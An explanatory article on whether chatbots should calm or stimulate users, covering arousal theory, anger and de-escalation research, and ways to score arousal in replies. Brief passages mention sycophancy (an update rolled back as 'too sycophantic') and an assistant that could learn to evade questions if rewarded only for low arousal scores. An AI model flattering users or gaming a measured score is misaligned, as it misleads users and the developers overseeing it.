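# Emotional Arousal in Chatbot Conversation: Should Assistants Calm or Stimulate Their Users?

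## What is emotional arousal, and how can a chatbot's style change it?

Emotional arousal is how activated a person's emotional state is, from drowsy or calm at one end to excited, furious or panicked at the other. It is separate from valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is. Someone who has just won a prize and someone who has just seen their car stolen may be equally aroused, with opposite valence. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can give advice in an agitated or a quiet manner. It is an open question whether that manner spreads to the people who read it, whether they are better off stirred or calm, and whether developers should train for either.

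### Two axes, and a dispute about one of them

The usual map of valence and arousal is a circle from the psychologist Russell's *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980). The horizontal axis runs from displeasure on the left to pleasure on the right, and the vertical axis runs from sleepiness at the bottom to high arousal at the top. Russell asked 36 students to sort 28 emotion words into eight categories, then used their choices to calculate an angle for each word, measured anticlockwise from pleasure at 0°. "Excited" came out at 48.6°, which is pleasant and high in arousal. "Angry" fell in the upper left, which is unpleasant and high in arousal. "Calm", at 316.2°, is pleasant and low in arousal. "Sad", at 207.5°, is in the lower left but only 27.5° below the horizontal, so it is very unpleasant but only moderately low in arousal.

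Those positions describe what people think emotion words mean. Russell also asked 343 students how they felt that day, and their answers formed a similar circle. Their scores for pleasure and arousal correlated at 0.36, so students who felt better also tended to feel more activated. The correlation is weak enough that a study that finds chatbot users feel better afterwards doesn't establish whether they are calmer.

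A single scale from sleep to frenzy also can't easily describe someone who is tense and tired at once. In *Toward a Psychological Theory of Multidimensional Activation (Arousal)*, Thayer (1978) replaced it with two scales. One runs from tiredness to energy and responds most to physical exercise. The other runs from calmness to tension, and meditation has its clearest effect on this one. In an experiment that Thayer describes, people under the strongest anxiety reported the most tension, but also more tiredness and less energy than people under milder anxiety. Eight women who kept records on days when they felt very depressed also reported being tense, tired and short of energy.

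*Activation-Deactivation Adjective Check List*, an overview of the questionnaire for these states, calls them energetic arousal and tense arousal. Both are diagonals on Russell's map. According to *Acute Effects of a Single Bout of Walking on Affective Responses*, energetic arousal rises from tired and drowsy in the lower left to lively in the upper right, while tense arousal rises from calm in the lower right to jittery in the upper left. Russell regarded Thayer's dimensions as roughly his own axes rotated within the same space. The choice of axes still matters for a chatbot, because a reply that lowers an angry person's tense arousal moves them towards calm, whereas one that lowers their energetic arousal may just tire them.

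Smith, Woodard and Pollak (2024), in *Arousal May Not Be Anything to Get Excited About*, argue that the concept is ambiguous and that the evidence for its role in emotion is mixed. In the experiments reported in *How Are You Feeling?*, arousal looked like a separate dimension when people rated their feelings on one scale from negative to positive. But when they rated pleasant and unpleasant feelings on two scales, the sum of the ratings matched their felt arousal. Arousal may therefore be little more than the total amount of feeling, in which case an assistant that lowered it would reduce pleasure as well as distress.

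Bodily signals alone do not settle whether someone is emotionally aroused. *From physiology to experience* distinguishes physiological arousal from experienced arousal and reduces neither to one bodily signal. In *Neural sensitivity to the heartbeat is modulated by fluctuations in affective arousal*, people's ratings of their own arousal had no clear link to their heart rate. The term is still useful, because people do get worked up, but a claim to have calmed someone should specify whether tension, energy, pulse or a self-rating went down.

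### The arousal in a reply and the arousal in its reader

Expressed arousal is what the wording, punctuation, pace or voice of a reply conveys. Felt arousal is what the person reading or hearing the reply experiences. Expressed arousal may not produce felt arousal. *Don't Get Too Excited* (Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier study of virtual humans, which are computer-generated characters. The characters produced the intended valence in their users, but users only recognised the characters' arousal and did not feel it themselves. This is one second-hand result about characters rather than chat replies, but it is a reason to be cautious about judging a chatbot's effect from its wording or punctuation. A calm reply could also increase arousal, because a furious user may read it as indifference and become angrier.

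A calm style, then, is a style with low expressed arousal. In ordinary speech "calm" also suggests contentment, and Russell's students placed the word on the pleasant side of the circle, but quiet wording can carry bad news or disagreement just as well. Some neighbouring terms need to stay apart from it:

- Neutral describes the centre of Russell's map, a state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant and neither activated nor drowsy.
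- Cold means lacking in friendliness, and a cold reply can be quiet or shrill.
- Sedated describes a person near the bottom of the circle, where "tired" and "sleepy" lie. A calm person can still think hard and act, while a sedated one has lost energy as well as tension.

Explicit calming means telling the user to calm down or take a breath, which a reply can do even in a frantic tone.

Several features of text may convey arousal. Intensifiers ("absolutely", "so"), exclamation marks, capitals and many emoji are the easiest to spot. Superlatives ("the worst betrayal imaginable") and dramatic framing, such as treating an office dispute as a war, make events seem more extreme. Urgent wording makes time seem short. A cliffhanger question, such as "Do you want to know what your manager is probably thinking?", withholds information and invites another message. In a spoken reply, pace and pitch have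 some of the same effects.

Some evidence suggests that language models have absorbed these associations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. The pattern for "desperate" makes the model more likely to output the word "urgent", and the pattern for "sad" makes exclamation marks less likely. Because sadness differs from excitement in both valence and arousal, the second finding cannot show which of the two an exclamation mark conveys. People also find it hard to judge arousal in others. In *How self-states help*, observers who watched 15-second video clips from coaching sessions agreed poorly on how aroused the person was.

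### One piece of advice in four styles

Suppose a user writes that they are about to resign by email because a colleague took credit for their work. A sensible assistant might suggest leaving the email unsent tonight, collecting the files that prove who did the work, and speaking to the manager tomorrow. The table shows that advice worded in four ways, one for each quadrant of Russell's map.

| Expressed state | Reply |
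|---|---|
| Pleasant, high arousal (excitement) | "You have SO much going for you here! Don't send that email tonight. Grab the files that prove the work is yours and go win your manager over tomorrow. This could be your best moment yet! 🔥" |
| Unpleasant, high arousal (anger, alarm) | "Stop! What they did is outrageous, and sending that email tonight would be a disaster. Grab the files that prove the work is yours right now, and confront your manager first thing tomorrow!" |
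| Unpleasant, low arousal (sadness) | "That's a sad thing to find out, and it may not be put right. Leave the email tonight. Keep the files that show the work is yours, and mention it to your manager tomorrow, for what it's worth." |
| Pleasant, low arousal (calm) | "You did good work, and there is a record of it. Leave the email in your drafts tonight. Put the files that show the work is yours in a folder, and talk to your manager tomorrow. There's time." |

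The four replies give nearly the same three steps but use different verbs. The first two tell the user to "grab" the files, while the others say to "keep" them or "put" them in a folder. The talk with the manager is something to "win" in the first reply, a confrontation in the second, and a mention or simply a talk in the other two. Capitals, a superlative, an emoji and exclamation marks raise the arousal of the first reply, and the words "stop", "outrageous", "disaster" and "right now" raise that of the second. The two quiet replies have none of these and differ from each other in valence, since one uses "sad" and "may not be put right" and the other uses "good work" and "there's time".

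To test arousal alone, a researcher could compare the first reply with the fourth, or the second with the third, because the replies in each pair have roughly the same valence. Even then, the comparison would not isolate arousal completely. "This could be your best moment yet" contains a prediction as well as an emotional tone, and a user might act on the prediction.

### Where an assistant's style comes from

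A developer sets the style in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of human writing, and so learns how both frantic and composed people write. Fine-tuning on example conversations then teaches it to answer as one character, the assistant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score replies that nobody has rated, and training adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher. If raters picked the livelier reply a little more often than the quieter one, the reward model could learn to score liveliness highly and the assistant could become livelier, without anyone asking for excitement. Finally, the company that runs the product can add a system prompt, a set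 of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages, and users can change some settings themselves.

ChatGPT is an example of the last of these layers. In December 2025 OpenAI let users turn warmth, enthusiasm and emoji up or down separately, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). Enthusiasm is the closest of these to arousal, but it covers only pleasant arousal, and none of the new controls adjusted urgency or alarm. Developers can also change the default for everyone. OpenAI's May 2026 update to ChatGPT's default model reduced gratuitous emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

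Asking a chatbot for a different tone does not always change its writing much. In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to write at whatever valence and arousal the prompt specified. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. When they moved the request from one extreme to the other, the text's valence changed by about a quarter of the requested amount, and its arousal by about an eighth. Their scoring model measured arousal less accurately than valence, so some of the gap may be measurement noise. The scores describe only the text, and no human readers were involved.

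### Why warmth and sycophancy are different things

Much of the public argument about chatbot tone concerns sycophancy or warmth. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Warmth is friendliness and expressed care. OpenAI has evidently treated them as distinct. It rolled back one update for being "too sycophantic" and later made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after users found it cold, according to ARY News' *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025).

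Sycophancy and warmth can both change while arousal stays the same. For the user with the resignation email, "Resigning tonight is the right decision" and "Resigning tonight is probably a mistake" are equally calm replies, but if the assistant has good reason to think that resigning would hurt the user, only the first is sycophantic. Similarly, "I'm sorry this happened. Leave the email until morning, and we can look at it together" is warmer than "Leave the email until morning, then revise it", but no more agitated. "Yes! Quit tonight!" and "No! Don't you dare quit tonight!" give opposite answers at about the same high level of arousal. A test that scores replies for flattery or friendliness could therefore miss a change in arousal.

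That gap is the reason for proposing that developers make arousal a design target in its own right, something they measure and train for separately. The proposal needs three claims to hold:

1. A chatbot's style changes felt arousal. If users merely notice that a reply is excited, as people did with the virtual humans, then quieter wording is a matter of taste.
2. High arousal often harms users. The word "often" is important here, because excitement about good news may do no damage, and a person whose home is on fire needs urgency.
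3. Current training does not already deal with the problem. If work against sycophancy also happened to remove the agitated replies that do harm, a separate target would add cost and the risk of dull or dismissive answers, with little to show for it.

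## What does being worked up or calm do to people?

Psychologists studied the harms of high arousal long before chatbots existed, and they have studied anger most thoroughly. They have also studied how arousal affects thinking, self-control and sharing, and how one person works up or calms another. Few of these studies measured arousal itself. Most tried to change it and then measured something else, such as anger, choices or symptoms.

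### Anger and the case against venting

Sophie Kjærvik, who studies violence prevention, told VCU Magazine that she wanted to debunk the idea behind rage rooms, where customers pay to smash objects. This common belief, which psychologists call the catharsis theory, is that anger builds up and that shouting or hitting something releases it.

Kjærvik and Bushman (2024), in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, pooled 154 research reports on 10,189 people. The reports covered activities meant to lower bodily arousal (such as deep breathing, muscle relaxation, mindfulness, meditation and slow yoga) and activities expected to raise it (such as jogging, cycling, hitting a bag or screaming into a pillow). The outcomes were anger, hostility and aggression, mostly self-reported. They sorted the activities by their expected effect on arousal and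 did not pool measurements of arousal itself.

Hedges' g expresses each effect as the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A negative value means less anger or aggression. At −0.63, the average person after a calming activity would be less angry than roughly 74% of a comparison group.

| Activity | Effect (g) | 95% interval | Effects pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All arousal-lowering** | −0.63 | −0.82 to −0.43 | 299 |
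| Meditation | −1.55 | −2.22 to −0.87 | 38 |
| Mindfulness | −0.53 | −0.70 to −0.36 | 152 |
| Relaxation | −0.45 | −0.65 to −0.26 | 75 |
| Yoga | −0.41 | −0.63 to −0.19 | 28 |
| **All arousal-raising** | −0.02 | −0.13 to 0.09 | 146 |
| Jogging | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.42 | 17 |
| Punching or kicking an object | −0.13 | −0.30 to 0.03 | 7 |
| Aerobic exercise | −0.29 | −0.53 to −0.05 | 22 |
| Ball sports | −0.36 | −0.67 to −0.05 | 7 |

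The aggressive activities, which should have reduced anger if venting worked, had an average effect of −0.03, about the same as the non-aggressive ones. This is evidence that venting doesn't help, but it doesn't show that venting makes people angrier.

Arousal can't be the whole explanation, because jogging and ball sports both raise the heart rate but had opposite effects. Kjærvik and Bushman suggest that play brings pleasant feelings. *Effects of different types of physical exercise interventions on aggressive behavior*, a meta-analysis of studies of children and adolescents, also found that exercise reduced anger. Across 12 studies with 1,709 participants, the reduction was 0.64 standard deviations, as large as the average for calming activities, though results varied widely between studies.

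The calming activities worked for students and non-students, for criminal offenders, and for people with intellectual disabilities. Most of the samples came from Western countries. The results are weaker in the places that matter most for an angry person in conversation:

- **Provocation.** Kjærvik and Bushman write that lowering arousal helped even people whom researchers had provoked. Their own estimate for that group was only −0.22, with an interval that just reached zero, against −0.68 for everyone else.
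- **Who reported the change.** The effect was −0.68 when people rated themselves and −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, when parents, teachers or others rated them.
- **What else the activity contained.** Programmes that also worked on people's thinking had an effect of −0.73. Those that only lowered arousal had about half that, −0.34.

People can also act less aggressively without feeling less angry. In *A “Proof of Concept” Randomized Controlled Trial of a Video Game*, children in anger control training played either a game that required them to regulate their emotions or a sham version. Those who played the real game became less aggressive, but their self-reported anger fell no more than the other group's.

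The meta-analysis's breakdown by activity has no category for complaining to a listener, aloud or in writing. So although it is good evidence against hitting a punching bag to vent anger, it only indirectly applies to a user who types out a grievance to a chatbot.

### The inverted U

Textbooks give a different rule for thinking and working: people perform best at moderate arousal and worse when it is higher or lower. This pattern, an inverted U on a graph, is usually called the Yerkes-Dodson law, after an experiment on mice that did not measure arousal.

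Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, found that the best shock for teaching mice a task was weaker when the task was harder. They trained forty mice to enter a white box and gave them an electric shock when they tried a black one. They varied the strength of the shock and the difference in brightness between the boxes, and counted the tests each mouse needed before it stopped making errors. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, the strongest shock (420 units on their scale) produced the fastest learning. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, mice learned fastest at 195 units and more slowly with weaker or stronger shocks.

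Nieuwenhuis (2024), in *Arousal and performance*, notes that Yerkes and Dodson's experiment had only two to four mice in each condition. A later reanalysis that defined learning speed differently produced a straight line for the hard task instead of a curve. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed an inverted U for arousal in 1955, and Nieuwenhuis suggests renaming it Hebb's curve. Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007), in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, trace how later writers put Yerkes and Dodson's names on Hebb's curve and left out the easy task, in which mice had learned faster as the shocks got stronger.

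The inverted U is the idea that people perform best at moderate levels of arousal. *A disinhibitory circuit mechanism explains a general principle of peak performance* (2024) described the existing evidence for it in people as "mixed at best" and added some of the strongest. Volunteers each completed about 3,500 trials in which they had to detect or tell apart faint sights and sounds. The researchers used pupil size just before each trial as an index of arousal. People were most accurate and quickest when their pupils were medium-sized.

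The level of arousal at which people do best can shift. In a follow-up study, *Adaptive arousal regulation*, Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues (2025) gave 28 people atomoxetine, a drug that raised their heart rate, blood pressure and pupil size. The participants still did best in the middle of their new range. If the best level were fixed, the drug should have pushed them past it, and they should have done worse as their arousal rose further. The study therefore gives developers no support for rewarding a model that brings every user to one "optimal" level.

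These experiments tracked small, spontaneous changes in people who were looking at faint patterns in a laboratory. *Tracing Pupils and Performance*, a conference abstract, reports that even there the relationship depends on the timescale. Less evidence supports the law outside the laboratory. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, argues that it has no factual basis as a guide to stress at work, and *How Does Stakes-Based Pressure Affect Performance?* (2025), a review of sport and other jobs, calls the evidence limited. Nobody has shown that the curve describes decisions such as whether to resign.

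### Narrowed attention, rash choices and sharing

An older theory explains why difficulty should matter. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that strong emotion reduces the number of cues a person can use. As Diamond and colleagues explain it, this improves performance on a simple task because people stop using irrelevant cues, but it hurts performance on a task that depends on many cues because they stop using relevant ones too. Witnesses to an armed robbery, for instance, may remember the gun and little else. Nieuwenhuis adds that this narrowing helps in an emergency, when a person needs to pick out what is urgent and act quickly.

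According to this theory, the user with the resignation email may think about the insult and neglect the rent, the notice period and the evidence in their files. If they were calmer, they could weigh more of these. This applies the theory to a kind of case where no one has tested it.

The evidence that arousal makes people choose rashly is weaker than most people would expect. Researchers often test this with delay discounting, in which people choose between amounts such as €20 now and €40 in a month. In the standard model, an amount A received after a delay D has a present value of A/(1 + kD), where a higher k means more impatience. For someone with a k of 1 per month, €40 in a month is worth €20 today. Sohn, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of emotional arousal on inter-temporal decision-making*, found that people chose more impulsively after highly arousing pictures, whether pleasant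 or unpleasant, than after neutral ones.

Stress does not reliably have the same effect. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 experiments that stressed people with methods such as ice water or a speech before judges. The average effect was −0.18 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.20. An earlier meta-analysis had found a moderate-to-large effect, but it included many studies that only asked people how stressed their lives were. Acute stress is unpleasant as well as arousing, so this result does not rule out an effect of excitement.

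Whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant may matter more than arousal for some kinds of self-control. In *Core components of emotional impulsivity*, which tracked people's mouse movements, unpleasant pictures made it harder to stop an action already under way, while pleasant ones did not. The link between arousal and performance also differs from person to person. In *Emotion-related impulsivity and risky decision-making*, Elliott, Johnson and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which higher arousal, judged from the pupils, went with better accuracy in people who rarely act rashly when emotional and worse accuracy in those who often do. In their own analysis of 51 studies, people with that tendency to act rashly took only slightly more risks on laboratory tasks (β = 0.086).

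A better-known result concerns sexual arousal, a narrower state. In *The heat of the moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) asked male students to make hypothetical sexual decisions while aroused or not. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that repeated the test with 91 men and women, found that arousal changed their answers less than in the original study.

Arousal is more clearly linked to what people pass on. Berger and Milkman (2012), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, analysed three months of New York Times articles. Those that evoked awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to reach the paper's most-emailed list, and those that evoked sadness were less likely. Awe is pleasant and anger is not, so valence alone can't explain the pattern. In an experiment reported in *Arousal Increases Social Transmission of Information* (2011), Berger had students jog on the spot or sit still. The joggers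 were more willing to email an unrelated article.

Clicking follows a different pattern from sharing. In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used thousands of randomised headline tests from the website Upworthy. Sad words increased clicks, fearful and joyful words reduced them, and angry words made no clear difference. If arousal drove all engagement, fearful words should have drawn more clicks than sad ones. Evidence about what people forward to friends therefore does not establish what will keep them reading, let alone talking to a chatbot.

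### How one person's arousal changes another's

*Emotional Contagion* (Hatfield, Cacioppo and Rapson, 1994) gives the classic account of how emotions spread. People automatically copy one another's facial expressions, voices and postures, and this makes them feel something of what the other person feels. Text lacks most of these channels.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*, tested whether emotions spread through text alone. They altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were tiny, and the experiment measured only how positive or negative people's words were, not how they felt or how aroused they were.

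A person's composed manner can make their conversation partner more worked up. Butler, Egloff and colleagues (2003), in *The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression*, had pairs of women who were strangers discuss an upsetting topic. When they told one woman to hide her emotions, her partner's blood pressure rose more than in ordinary conversation. There was no such extra rise when they told her to think about the topic in a way that made it less upsetting. Both instructions should reduce visible emotion, but hiding emotion also disrupted the conversation, and an unresponsive partner may be stressful to talk to.

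Too much responsiveness also has drawbacks. Psychologists call it "co-rumination" when friends go over problems again and again, speculating about causes and dwelling on bad feelings. Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007), in *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination with Friendship and Emotional Adjustment*, followed 813 schoolchildren for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more went on to have closer friendships and more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Boys who did so had closer friendships but no increase in symptoms. The researchers measured symptoms and closeness, not arousal, and their design can't prove cause. Still, the findings help explain why people might value a conversation that leaves them worse off.

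Whether talking helps seems to depend on what the listener says. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, showed people a distressing film, then had them discuss it with a listener. Sympathy and validation made them feel closer to the listener but did little for their distress. When the listener helped them see the events differently, their distress fell. Psychologists call such help interpersonal emotion regulation. The result fits the anger meta-analysis, which found that calming activities worked better when they also changed how people thought.

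### Critical families and agitated patients

Psychiatry has two bodies of work on how other people's manner affects someone who is already vulnerable. The first is about "expressed emotion", which researchers measure by interviewing a relative of the patient and scoring the relative's criticism, hostility and emotional over-involvement, such as excessive self-sacrifice. This is different from expressed arousal, because a relative who speaks quietly can still score high.

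*Expressed Emotion and Psychiatric Relapse* (Butzlaff and Hooley, 1998) pooled 27 studies of schizophrenia and found that patients relapsed more often if they lived with relatives who scored high on expressed emotion, with a correlation of about 0.3. The link was stronger for mood and eating disorders. A 2021 meta-analysis by Ma and colleagues also found that expressed emotion predicted relapse in schizophrenia. Severe illness may also make relatives more critical, so the direction of causation is unclear.

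In *Bodily Reactions to People and Events in Schizophrenia*, Tarrier, Vaughn and colleagues (1979) recorded electrical activity in patients' skin, which increases with bodily arousal. The activity settled when a relative with low expressed emotion came into the room, but stayed high when the relative had high expressed emotion. This suggests that whether patients calm down depends partly on who is with them. The relatives differed in how critical and intrusive they were, so the finding is a stronger reason to avoid contempt and fussing than to avoid an excited tone.

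The second body of work concerns agitated patients in emergency departments. Project BETA, a set of guidelines from the American Association for Emergency Psychiatry, includes the consensus statement *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient* (Richmond, Berlin and colleagues, 2012). The statement advises clinicians to keep their distance, avoid provocation, and have only one person talk to the patient. They should use short sentences and simple words, repeat themselves, and give the patient time to take in each message. They should also find out what the patient wants, agree with whatever they honestly can, state clearly which behaviour is unacceptable, and offer realistic choices.

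Much of this guidance goes beyond a calm tone. A clinician who spoke soothingly but ignored the patient's request would violate it, as would one who agreed with a delusion to keep the peace. The statement suggests agreeing with whatever is true in what the patient says, or admitting disagreement.

Clinicians often teach this advice but have rarely tested it. Richmond and colleagues relied largely on expert opinion. In a 2017 Cochrane review of medical evidence, Du and colleagues found no qualifying randomised trials of de-escalation for agitation caused by psychosis. Trials are hard to run because staff can't ethically withhold basic courtesy from a frightened patient. The guidance is therefore based on what experienced clinicians think works, and it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the calm manner.

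### When calming down is the wrong advice

The best-known evidence against calming is Brooks's *Get Excited* (2014). Most people Brooks surveyed thought that someone nervous before a big performance should try to calm down. Brooks then told people how to describe or approach their feelings before they sang karaoke, gave a speech or took a maths test.

Singers who first said "I am excited" scored about 80% for accuracy in the karaoke game, while those who said "I am anxious" scored about 53%. Speakers who said "I am excited" came across as more persuasive and confident than those who said "I am calm". People told to get excited did better on the maths test than those told to stay calm.

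Relabelling anxiety did not slow people's hearts. Brooks argues that anxiety and excitement are both high in arousal, so moving from one to the other requires only a change in valence, while becoming calm requires a change in both, which is difficult a minute before going on stage. Bosshard and Gomez (2024) pooled trials of related methods that teach people to see stress as useful and found a small average improvement in performance, so the gap between Brooks's singers is probably a poor guide to the general effect.

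Brooks's results are consistent with the research on anger. The singers had to perform immediately, and their energy was somewhat useful to them, whereas a person about to send a furious email doesn't have to perform and can wait until the next day. Lowering arousal is most likely to be a mistake when the person has to act soon, the action needs energy, and the feeling can plausibly take on a better meaning, as with a user who has a job interview in ten minutes.

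### From people to a chatbot's text

A text chatbot has no face or posture for a user to copy, and it can't step back from an agitated person or notice a clenched fist. Voice assistants add pace and pitch but lack the rest. The results most likely to carry over to chatbots are those that depend on what someone says, such as offering another way to see an event, agreeing only with what is true, or giving one short instruction at a time.

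Some calming activities work without a person to deliver them. In the anger meta-analysis, activities such as relaxation and mindfulness that people followed on a digital device had an effect of −0.40, with an interval from −0.50 to −0.30. People took up these activities knowingly. The result therefore supports using a chatbot to guide a willing user through a breathing exercise, but it does not show that an ordinary answer in calm prose will lower anyone's anger.

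The relationship is harder for a chatbot to replace. A mother's criticism hurts partly because she is the patient's mother, and a friend's sympathy matters partly because the friend chose to be there. Users may discount criticism or sympathy from a machine. Co-rumination could be a greater risk with a chatbot than with a friend, because friends get tired, change the subject or go to bed, while a chatbot can go over the same grievance for as long as the user keeps typing.

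## How can the arousal in a reply, and in its reader, be measured?

Expressed arousal is much easier to measure than felt arousal, because a program can score the wording of thousands of chatbot replies in minutes, while measuring the replies' effect on readers takes volunteers, questionnaires or sensors. Both are harder to measure than valence.

### Word lists

The simplest way to score a text for arousal is to look up each word's rating in a list and average the ratings. The largest hand-rated list is the National Research Council Canada's NRC VAD lexicon, which scores words for valence, arousal and dominance (how powerful or in control something seems). The latest version, 2.1, has 44,928 words and 10,073 phrases (Mohammad, 2025, *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*). For arousal, raters placed each new term on a seven-point scale from inactive or calm to active or aroused, and Mohammad rescaled the averages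 to run from −1 to 1. When Mohammad split the raters into random halves, the two halves' arousal scores correlated at 0.98.

That figure shows that people agree about isolated words, which are a poor guide to sentences. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) describes an older list in which "grain", "calm" and "dull" had the lowest arousal and "sex", "gun" and "insanity" had the highest. A calm answer about gun laws would score high because of its topic. Averaging word scores also ignores negation, capitals and exclamation marks. Mohammad warns against judging a single sentence by its words and recommends comparing large amounts of text.

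Word lists don't fully separate arousal from valence either. According to *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024), very pleasant and very unpleasant words in the NRC lexicon usually have high arousal too. A reply full of praise can thus score high on arousal just because its words are positive. Comparisons between languages are even riskier. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) used a different list for each language, and the arousal scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.22 in English and 0.03 in French.

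### Models trained on rated sentences

A regressor is a model that outputs a number instead of a category. One trained on whole sentences can account for "not" and punctuation. It is usually trained on EmoBank, a set of 10,062 English sentences from sources such as headlines, blogs, fiction, letters and travel guides. In *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) had five people rate each sentence for the writer's emotion and five rate it for the emotion it would evoke in an average reader. These can differ. For example, "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final" may be neutral for the journalist who writes it and upsetting for a French reader.

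Kim and Khalid built a regressor on EmoBank to score replies in their training experiment. They checked it with the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the model's scores and the human ones, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set. A model that ranks sentences correctly still gets a lower result if its scores are all too high or too close to the middle. The regressor reached 0.79 for valence and 0.55 for arousal.

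Part of that gap comes from the human labels. Buechel and Hahn report that, in the reader ratings, one person's scores correlated with the group average at 0.74 for valence and 0.60 for arousal. These are ordinary correlations, so they aren't directly comparable with Kim and Khalid's figures. But they suggest that no model trained on these labels will measure arousal as well as valence. EmoBank also contains no chatbot replies, and Kim and Khalid note that most of its sentences are close to neutral. A regressor trained on it is therefore trained on few examples of the frantic writing that a developer would most want to catch.

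### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model to rate a text. This works fairly well on single words. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, found that ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated with human ratings at 0.79 for arousal and 0.90 for valence. Sentences are harder to rate. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, asked four small or inexpensive models how each of 2,000 EmoBank sentences would make a reader feel. Correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal and from 0.49 to 0.67 for valence, though stronger models may do better.

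*REGARD* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to ordinary chatbot use. It asked 19 models, in Russian, for their views on 500 people, places, events and other subjects from the post-Soviet region, and used two other models to judge the answers. On the 1988 Spitak earthquake in Armenia, YandexGPT wrote about the lessons for earthquake safety and scored 0.60 for arousal on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma 4 wrote about a colossal catastrophe and a wound that has not healed, and scored 0.95. Both answers were negative, so measuring valence alone would have missed most of the difference.

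The two judges' arousal scores for individual answers correlated with each other at only 0.46, and the average of their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.57. But when Chetvergov and colleagues ranked the 19 models by average arousal, the judges' rankings correlated at 0.93. Random errors in the scores largely cancel out when averaged over hundreds of answers. Judges are therefore better suited to comparing two versions of an assistant than to deciding whether one reply went too far.

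Averaging the judges' scores does not remove errors they share. In one case the judges gave 0.50 to an answer that praised a scientist's "enormous contribution", while human raters gave it 0.25. Models that gave more generic, templated answers also had lower average arousal scores (a correlation of −0.81). The groups of models still differed after the researchers removed generic answers, so the scores reflected more than evasion. But a developer who rewarded low scores alone might get an assistant that avoids the question.

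*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found another possible bias. It tested 17 models on everyday scenarios in seven languages. The models had to say what a person in the scenario would feel, and native speakers supplied the correct answers. The models tended to pick high-arousal emotions too often and low-arousal ones too rarely. On the text-only scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose unpleasant high-arousal emotions 10.6 percentage points more often than the native speakers, and GPT-4o chose pleasant high-arousal ones 14.2 points more often.

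A judge with this bias might score a sad or contented reply as more agitated than it is. The evidence is indirect, because the models guessed a character's emotion and never rated the arousal of a text. In English, their biases were also mostly near zero. A judge that adds the same amount to every score still gets the difference between two replies right. The greater danger is a judge that overstates arousal more in some kinds of reply than in others.

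### One sentence, three scores

Suppose an assistant tells the user with the resignation email, "This is not a disaster, and nothing urgent has to happen tonight." The scores below are invented to show how the methods can give different results. Zero is the midpoint of the scale, and higher numbers mean more arousal.

| Method | How it produces a score | Score (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Averages the four words on the list: "disaster" (0.7), "urgent" (0.8), "happen" (0.0) and "tonight" (−0.1) | 0.35 |
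| EmoBank regressor | Predicts the average human rating of the sentence, 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 | −0.10 |
| Language-model judge | Rates how a reader would feel, from calm (1) to excited (5), and answers 2.0 | −0.50 |

The word list puts the sentence on the aroused side because "disaster" and "urgent" count in full despite the negations. Dividing by all the words in the text, as the study of American and Chinese posts did, would lower the score from 0.35 to 0.12. The judge's answer looks the most sensible, but a frightened user might fix on the word "disaster" and feel worse, which none of the three methods can detect.

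### Asking the reader

The standard questionnaire for felt arousal is the Self-Assessment Manikin (SAM), a row of cartoon figures that range from calm to excited. People choose the figure closest to how they feel, usually on a nine-point scale. It takes seconds and needs little vocabulary. But its single arousal score can't separate Thayer's two scales, tension and energy, so a tired user who becomes livelier and a worried user who becomes tenser may both move up by two points. A study of chatbots should also ask about each separately.

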